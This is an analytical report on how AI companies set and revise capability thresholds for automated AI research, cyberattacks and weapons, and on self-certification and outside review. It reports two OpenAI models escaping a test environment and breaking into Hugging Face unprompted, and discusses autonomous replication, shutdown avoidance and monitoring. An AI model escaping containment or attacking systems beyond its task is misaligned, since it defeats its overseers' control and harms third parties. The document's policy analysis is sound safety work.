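Anthropic's experts draft each risk report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that its models matter less because of other developers' models.

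At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Google also judges for itself whether a model has reached one of its levels. No outsider decides whether a threshold has been crossed at any of the three companies.

Anthropic must show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who could notice if the public version misled readers. They can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. Until July 2026, all regular-clearance staff had the right to see the unredacted version. Anthropic reduced the number because some information was very sensitive and the company was growing quickly.

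### How Anthropic's threshold changed

| In force from | Threshold | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running without people | To have some threshold while it learned more about the threats |
| October 2024 | An entry-level researcher's work, or dramatically faster progress. Replication becomes a checkpoint that prompts more tests | Replication at the levels first considered didn't need stronger safeguards, while AI research could outpace the company's ability to evaluate risks |
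| March 2025 | Entry-level work and dramatic acceleration become separate levels | To clarify which capabilities need stronger safeguards than the current ones |
| February 2026 | Work of large, top-tier teams, or two years of progress in one. The entry-level threshold disappears | One company can't keep overall risk low alone, and fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid |
| April 2026 | Clearer tests for replacement and for doubled progress | To reflect the original intent better |
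| July 2026 | Progress must also be twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed significantly | To exclude cases where AI only keeps progress on trend |

The reasons for the February 2026 rewrite concern the policy as a whole. They explain why Anthropic stopped making unconditional promises about safeguards better than they explain why it dropped the entry-level threshold.

In March 2025 Anthropic also made a less noticeable change. It withdrew its promise to define the tests for each new safety level before it built models at the level below, because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it strengthened its safeguards. This is more practical, but it lets a company define the next threshold when it already has a good idea of whether its models would meet it.

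The two later revisions in 2026 are more significant than they look. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, compares progress only with the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI. A further criterion is whether the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration. In July, Anthropic added a comparison with the fastest pace it had observed over at least three generations of models, and required that further acceleration "seems likely".

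The index described earlier rises by 14 points a year, when it would have risen by only 7 without AI. Its pace had doubled under April's wording, but under July's it would have to rise by 28 points a year to count as doubled. In explaining the change, Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### What companies concluded about their models

| Date | Subject | Finding on automated research |
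|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | No surveyed employee thought it could do an entry-level researcher's job |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Most automated tests saturated, and no surveyed employee expected it to replace a colleague within three months |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's risk report | Research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low risk, with acceleration in line with current trends |
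| Late September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Progress at least 1.5 times as fast |
| By early November 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Progress about 1.7 times as fast |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Threshold probably not met, with some uncertainty |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic as a company | Threshold met, based on expected future models |

The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who compared her colleagues' findings with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had apparently already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. When Anthropic concluded a few days later that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, Mowshowitz (2026) used the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here" for his discussion of automated research in *Fable and Mythos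 5.2*.

That charge is too strong if it means that the two November findings contradict each other, because one concerned a model and the other the company. But the difference could affect what Anthropic has to do. Its policy requires outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, and a model counts as highly capable if the company concludes that "it crosses" the research threshold. It isn't clear that this requirement applies if the company has crossed the threshold but no existing model has. Anthropic's promise to delay development when it has a clear lead doesn't have this gap, because the promise also covers models that the company is about to develop.

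The finding did not obviously cause a pause either. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a proactive step to meet a higher standard of safety and security, and said no incident had prompted it.

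OpenAI has been less explicit about self-improvement. In September it said that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening, which addresses the Critical level but doesn't settle whether Astra had reached the High level. The poll of its researchers suggests that a newer model had. OpenAI could remove the doubt by giving a finding for each level, with reasons.

### Whether the goalposts moved

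Critics of voluntary frameworks suspect that companies rewrite thresholds as their models approach them. Anthropic's timing gives some grounds for this suspicion. The company removed the entry-level threshold in the same month it reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated research tests. METR later reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that the risk from automated research was low at that time, and did not think it adequately supported that conclusion. The July revision took effect on the 8th, and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold by the 15th.

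Anthropic replies that the early wording did not describe the danger well. This is convincing for autonomous replication, because a model that can copy itself to another computer is worrying only if it can then cause harm or avoid being shut down. Anthropic also kept replication as a reason for further testing.

The reply is partly convincing for the entry-level threshold, because the 2026 policy's separate threshold for sabotage should more directly detect the danger that motivated it. But dropping the entry-level threshold also removes an early sign of automation, and Anthropic did not replace it with an alert threshold.

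The July change has the most suspicious timing, but it may have made no difference. It makes the threshold harder to meet only if progress without AI has slowed, and METR's central figures imply that it sped up. If Anthropic's pace was 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old pace. AI had then made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (1.9 / 1.18), which is also below the factor of two that April's wording required. These figures are very uncertain, but Anthropic later declared the threshold met under the stricter version, so any delay the revision caused was short.

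A company that revises its own threshold has a conflict of interest, even when it has good reasons for the change. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences. Readers can see what changed, but not whether any model would have crossed the old threshold.

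A developer could answer that question by publishing a finding under the old wording before the new wording takes effect. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to state in July 2026 whether it met April's test, and could then have explained why it thought that test was wrong. The rule would be easy to follow if models were far from the threshold, and hardest to follow in the cases where critics have most reason to be suspicious. A developer should still be free to lower a threshold immediately.

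### Self-certification and outside review

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decide whether they have crossed a threshold they wrote themselves, mostly using evidence that only they hold. A crossing can bring expensive security work, outside scrutiny or a halt, which gives a company reason not to declare one. But a company can also have reason to declare one. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it declared its threshold met, and some investors may see faster research as good news.

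The case for self-certification is that employees know the models best and can act quickly. Companies have also made findings against their own immediate interests, as OpenAI did when it placed Astra at the Critical level. But a few honest findings can't show how many borderline cases a company decided in its own favour.

According to Brinsa, METR, an outside reviewer, calculated from figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public version's claim that the speed-up was below two was true, but gave readers little idea of how close the figure was to two.

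METR's independence also has limits, because it needs the continued cooperation of the companies that give it access to their models. Its *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among them. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewing organisations must not have a financial interest in the company, and their success should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. The trust must also approve each reviewer.

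Reviews also come late. Anthropic's policy is to ask reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, but METR published its review of the February report in May and its review of the August report in November. Between August and November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. If progress is twice as fast as before, a review that takes three months appears after six months' worth of progress at the old rate. Testing before release is faster. METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it. But such tests cover one model and can't measure how fast a company is progressing. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had already set out a plan to assess each company as a whole, which suits an acceleration threshold better.

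The most serious weakness in Anthropic's procedure is that outside review becomes compulsory only after the company has found that a model crosses the threshold. If the company wrongly finds that a model does not cross it, nobody is required to check that finding. The trust can request a review at any time, and METR's two reviews show that Anthropic will allow one without being obliged to. A safer rule would require outside review at an alert threshold, for example once the upper end of the company's own estimate reached 1.5 times the old pace.

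Amodei would go much further. Mathur reports that he wants laws requiring companies to assess risks before they train or internally deploy new frontier models, with outside testing and resident evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. Regulators could block release, training or internal use if they judged the risk unacceptable. For automated research, the power over internal use matters most, because a company can speed up its work with a model it never sells. Using that power would require regulators who understand the research well enough to disagree with the people doing it, and few such people work outside the companies.

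### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union let developers choose where to set an automation threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish similar frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

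The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories agree to define measurable tiers of risk and to include a safety margin that allows for weak tests and for improvements made after testing. In most cases, they must also have independent evaluators test their riskiest models.

California defines a catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident. A doubling in the pace of research isn't such an incident, so a developer could comply without having an automation threshold. Anthropic deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. Similarly, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets legal requirements and explains that its *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. A company could therefore cross its own research threshold without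 crossing a legal one. The California rule on justifying changes is probably the most useful of these duties, but a company can satisfy it with a reason as brief as those in Anthropic's changelog.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit measured intelligence

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed basing industry-wide limits partly on perplexity, which would let developers decide when to slow down without measuring automation. The proposal builds on *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay by Jakub Pachocki. Anews reports that the limits could change as safeguards improve and people become more capable. OpenAI said that its pause in September had been costly, and that common rules would let a developer be cautious without losing ground to rivals.

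A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure about the next token (a word or part of one) as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, measured on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and recent models below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7, about 2.5 and below about 2.2. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the score is between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2.0.

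He argues against relying on automation because AI might transform one part of research while people still do the rest. He is most concerned about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. When OpenAI reached a score of about 0.76, its model began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. If the same happened with ideas for pretraining, models could improve suddenly at a company that still needed most of its researchers. A replacement threshold would not detect this, and an acceleration threshold would probably detect it late. Perplexity measures the resulting model "regardless of the degree of automation".

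Developers can also measure perplexity before anyone uses the model to do research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one measure of progress. He quotes a METR employee who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration came from using that power more efficiently.

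Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses. Companies use different training data and test sets, so their scores aren't comparable, and rivals can't test their models on OpenAI's internal code. Perplexity doesn't improve when a model learns to reason step by step before answering, though the model's abilities improve drastically. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more capable system through later training and better tools.

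Some text is impossible to predict, so nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. If that score is 0.50, moving from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 27% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.65, the same step removes 64%. Equal steps on the scale may therefore represent very different gains.

Deciding where to put the limit is also hard. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that he doesn't know what will appear at 0.70. He would tie the first limit to a concrete advance in monitoring, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. Developers would then not need to predict capabilities, but they would still have to agree on how good the new monitoring must be.

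Perplexity would work best as an alert threshold, with a common test set that an outside body keeps secret. It can't replace an automation threshold, because it would not detect a loss of human oversight.

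## Applying the method to cyber operations and weapons development

Developers also define thresholds for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons by the human work that AI could take over. The same questions apply as for AI research: what work, whose work, how well, at what cost and on what evidence. But every step in an attack or a weapons project must succeed, and the lack of a single skill may be all that stops people from completing it. The share of tasks that AI can do is therefore a poor guide to how close a model is to these thresholds.

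### The wording of the levels

The table covers OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's current policy. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a software flaw, and a hardened system is one its owner has protected well.

| Level | What AI does | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating "end-to-end" operations against reasonably hardened targets | Not stated |
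| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Finds unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and develops exploits for them, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets | Nothing for the exploits, and only a general goal for the attacks |
| OpenAI, biological, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | A basic technical background |
| OpenAI, biological, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or completes a full engineering or synthesis cycle through connected equipment | An expert in one case, nobody in the other |
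| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly helps people create or obtain weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and use them | A basic technical background |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Substitutes for one of a small number of world-leading specialists | The rest of a well-resourced team |

The levels that concern novices are assistance thresholds, and so is the half of OpenAI's biological Critical level in which AI enables an expert to develop a novel threat. Most of the remaining wording describes AI replacing people, but the thresholds differ in whom it replaces. OpenAI's cyber Critical level and the other half of its biological Critical level describe AI that does the work without people, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons requires AI to replace only one person.

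OpenAI uses the phrase "without human intervention" for both cyber exploits and the biological cycle, which is stricter than it needs to be to capture the danger. A model fails the literal test if somebody has to press a button halfway through, even though that person contributes no skill. A drafter could instead rule out only help that requires expertise. The biological threshold also depends on the connected equipment, so a model could meet it because laboratory machines had improved.

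### One missing specialist

Anthropic's weapons threshold concerns when AI could do the work of someone a team needs but has been unable to recruit, whereas an AI company's replacement threshold concerns researchers the company already employs.

Suppose a project has ten stages. A team has a 90% chance of completing each of the first nine, but only a 1% chance of completing the tenth, because nobody on the team has the necessary expertise.

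| What the model improves | Team's chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4% |
| The nine stages the team can already do, from 90% to 99% each | 0.9% |
| The tenth stage, from 1% to 50% | 19% |

A model that helps with nine stages roughly doubles the team's chance of success, while a model that helps only with the tenth makes it 50 times higher. The second model is more dangerous, but it would look much less capable if measured by the share of tasks it helps with.

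Anthropic defines the missing specialist unusually carefully. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. The specialist is one of perhaps hundreds in the world, and the weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic compares the team's position with what it would be if the best AI models were still those of 2023. Because the baseline year is fixed, small gains from one model to the next add up, as they do under OpenAI's 2024 baseline for AI research.

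The March 2025 version of the policy had a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to track the danger better. Naming the person the model replaces makes the threshold more definite than "substantially help" does, but the threshold still doesn't specify a success rate. If a team would have a 40% chance of success with the specialist and 20% with the model, it isn't clear whether the model is a substitute. It is also unclear how the threshold applies when a team lacks two specialists and the model can replace only one.

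Evidence is harder to get in these fields than in AI research, because no responsible developer can run the real project as a trial. OpenAI uses tests that approximate the dangerous work, and notes that some of them can help show that a model has not crossed a threshold but cannot show that it has. Anthropic's definition suggests a closer comparison, in which testers could choose a harmless project that needs similarly rare expertise, then give some teams a specialist and others the model. Such a trial would probably be small, because there are only a few hundred specialists to recruit from.

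### Counting steps in a simulated attack

Cyber operations are easier to simulate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a company's network with 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results for two Anthropic models:

| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
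| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |

The average measures how far a typical attempt gets, while the number of full completions measures how often the model reaches the goal by itself. Neither score determines the other. A model would average 16 steps if all ten attempts stopped halfway, or if five finished and five failed at the first step.

The average numbers of steps completed, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, partly hide that the models differed mainly in whether they could finish. Mythos Preview's three full completions account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's failed attempts.

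For a threshold that requires AI to work without people, full completions are the relevant score. The average is more useful as an early warning, because it can rise long before any model finishes. It also shows roughly how much a human partner would have to do. A model that always gets stuck at the same step could be dangerous if used by someone who can do that step.

The average also depends on how finely testers divide the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the same 32 steps into nine milestones. A model that completes half the steps has not necessarily completed half the milestones or half of the 20 hours of work.

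An early failure can also hide a later ability. In another AISI simulation, which involved industrial systems, Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary computer network, so the result doesn't show whether it could have attacked the industrial part. Testers can learn more by also starting some attempts partway through the chain. This matters because attackers may combine models, and two models might together finish a chain that neither could finish alone. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model saving time and money by building on the progress of a different one.

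Three successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. With so few attempts, chance could explain the differences.

Even a 30% success rate may be enough for an attacker. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, however, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also began after the attacker had gained access to the network, so it did not cover a whole attack.

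A perfect score therefore would not show that a model could automate whole operations against the "reasonably hardened" targets in OpenAI's High level. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access. Both AISI and RAND want future tests to include active defenders.

### The dispute over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed based on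 a plain reading of the criteria, but noted that the wording left room for dispute.

The wording offers two routes to Critical, one for exploits and one for whole attacks:

| Wording | Evidence from the break-in | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits "of all severity levels" | The models used at least one previously unknown flaw | Whether they also had to exploit the most severe kind |
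| "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | They got through OpenAI's test environment and into Hugging Face | Whether that was enough systems, and whether either was critical |
| "Novel strategies" for attacks | They worked out the attack themselves | Whether the strategy had to be new to human experts |
| "Hardened targets" | Both targets belonged to AI companies | How well protected they had to be |
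| "Only a high level desired goal" | Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face | Very little |

Johnson's doubt was about severity, which matters only for the exploit route. The critics had a stronger case under the attack route, which doesn't require many targets or flaws of every severity. That case depended on the meanings of "novel" and "hardened", which OpenAI had not defined. It also depended on which model had done what, because the threshold applies to a single model and two had taken part.

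Nolan reports that OpenAI did not say whether the models had met the Critical standard, but promised a technical report. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) put the company's previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level, but did not explain which part of the Critical definition they had failed to meet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had asked for such an explanation. It would have been more useful than the label, because outsiders could then have applied the same interpretation of the definition to the next model.

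An earlier disagreement was about which safeguards the High level requires. In February, critics said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at that level in cybersecurity, without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods. The framework mentions that condition where it describes the risk, but not where it lists the safeguards, so both sides could cite the text. Drafters should state each condition next to the safeguard it limits.

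### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests and advice from experts, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI says Astra played no part in the break-in.

OpenAI had been similarly cautious about the High level. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* explains that the company was planning as though each new model could reach that level. Scores on hacking puzzles had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November.

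The evidence for Astra mostly concerned the exploit route. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests developing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Even a result free of this problem would cover only half of the condition, which also requires the model to find the flaws. Expert-led assessments covered both halves, and in them Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits.

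It is less clear that this shows "many" systems or no human intervention. OpenAI described only two kinds of software and did not specify how much the experts helped. In its summary of the finding, it wrote that Astra could do the work "without a person guiding each step", which is weaker than "without human intervention" because a person could still guide a few steps. The finding was reasonable as a precaution, but it leaves other developers unsure how much human help would keep a model below the threshold.

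OpenAI restricted work on Astra before the formal finding, and from 7 August it also required monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. It restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. The framework's requirement to halt development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards therefore had its main effect while the company was still uncertain whether Astra was Critical.

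In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but in August 2026 it was still planning the revision. It therefore had to set standards for a Critical model while it was already developing one.

NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that a second model later received the same rating. OpenAI's researchers used that model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that its developer, Mozilla, rated as highly severe. This is strong evidence of what people can do with the model, but not of how much of the work it did alone.

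A developer could make the attack route clearer with wording like this invented example:

> Given only a written goal, the model succeeds in at least one of ten attempts on at least three of five test networks. An outside body builds the networks, keeps them secret and provides active defenders. The model may use any tools the company could build in three months. People may restart the software, but they may not choose targets, suggest methods or correct mistakes.

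The bar is set low, at one success in ten, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If results are independent, a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts on each network would meet this threshold about 77% of the time, while one that succeeds in 1% would meet it less than 1% of the time. The developer would still need a separate test for the exploit route, because a model could find severe flaws in widely used software without being able to carry out a whole attack.
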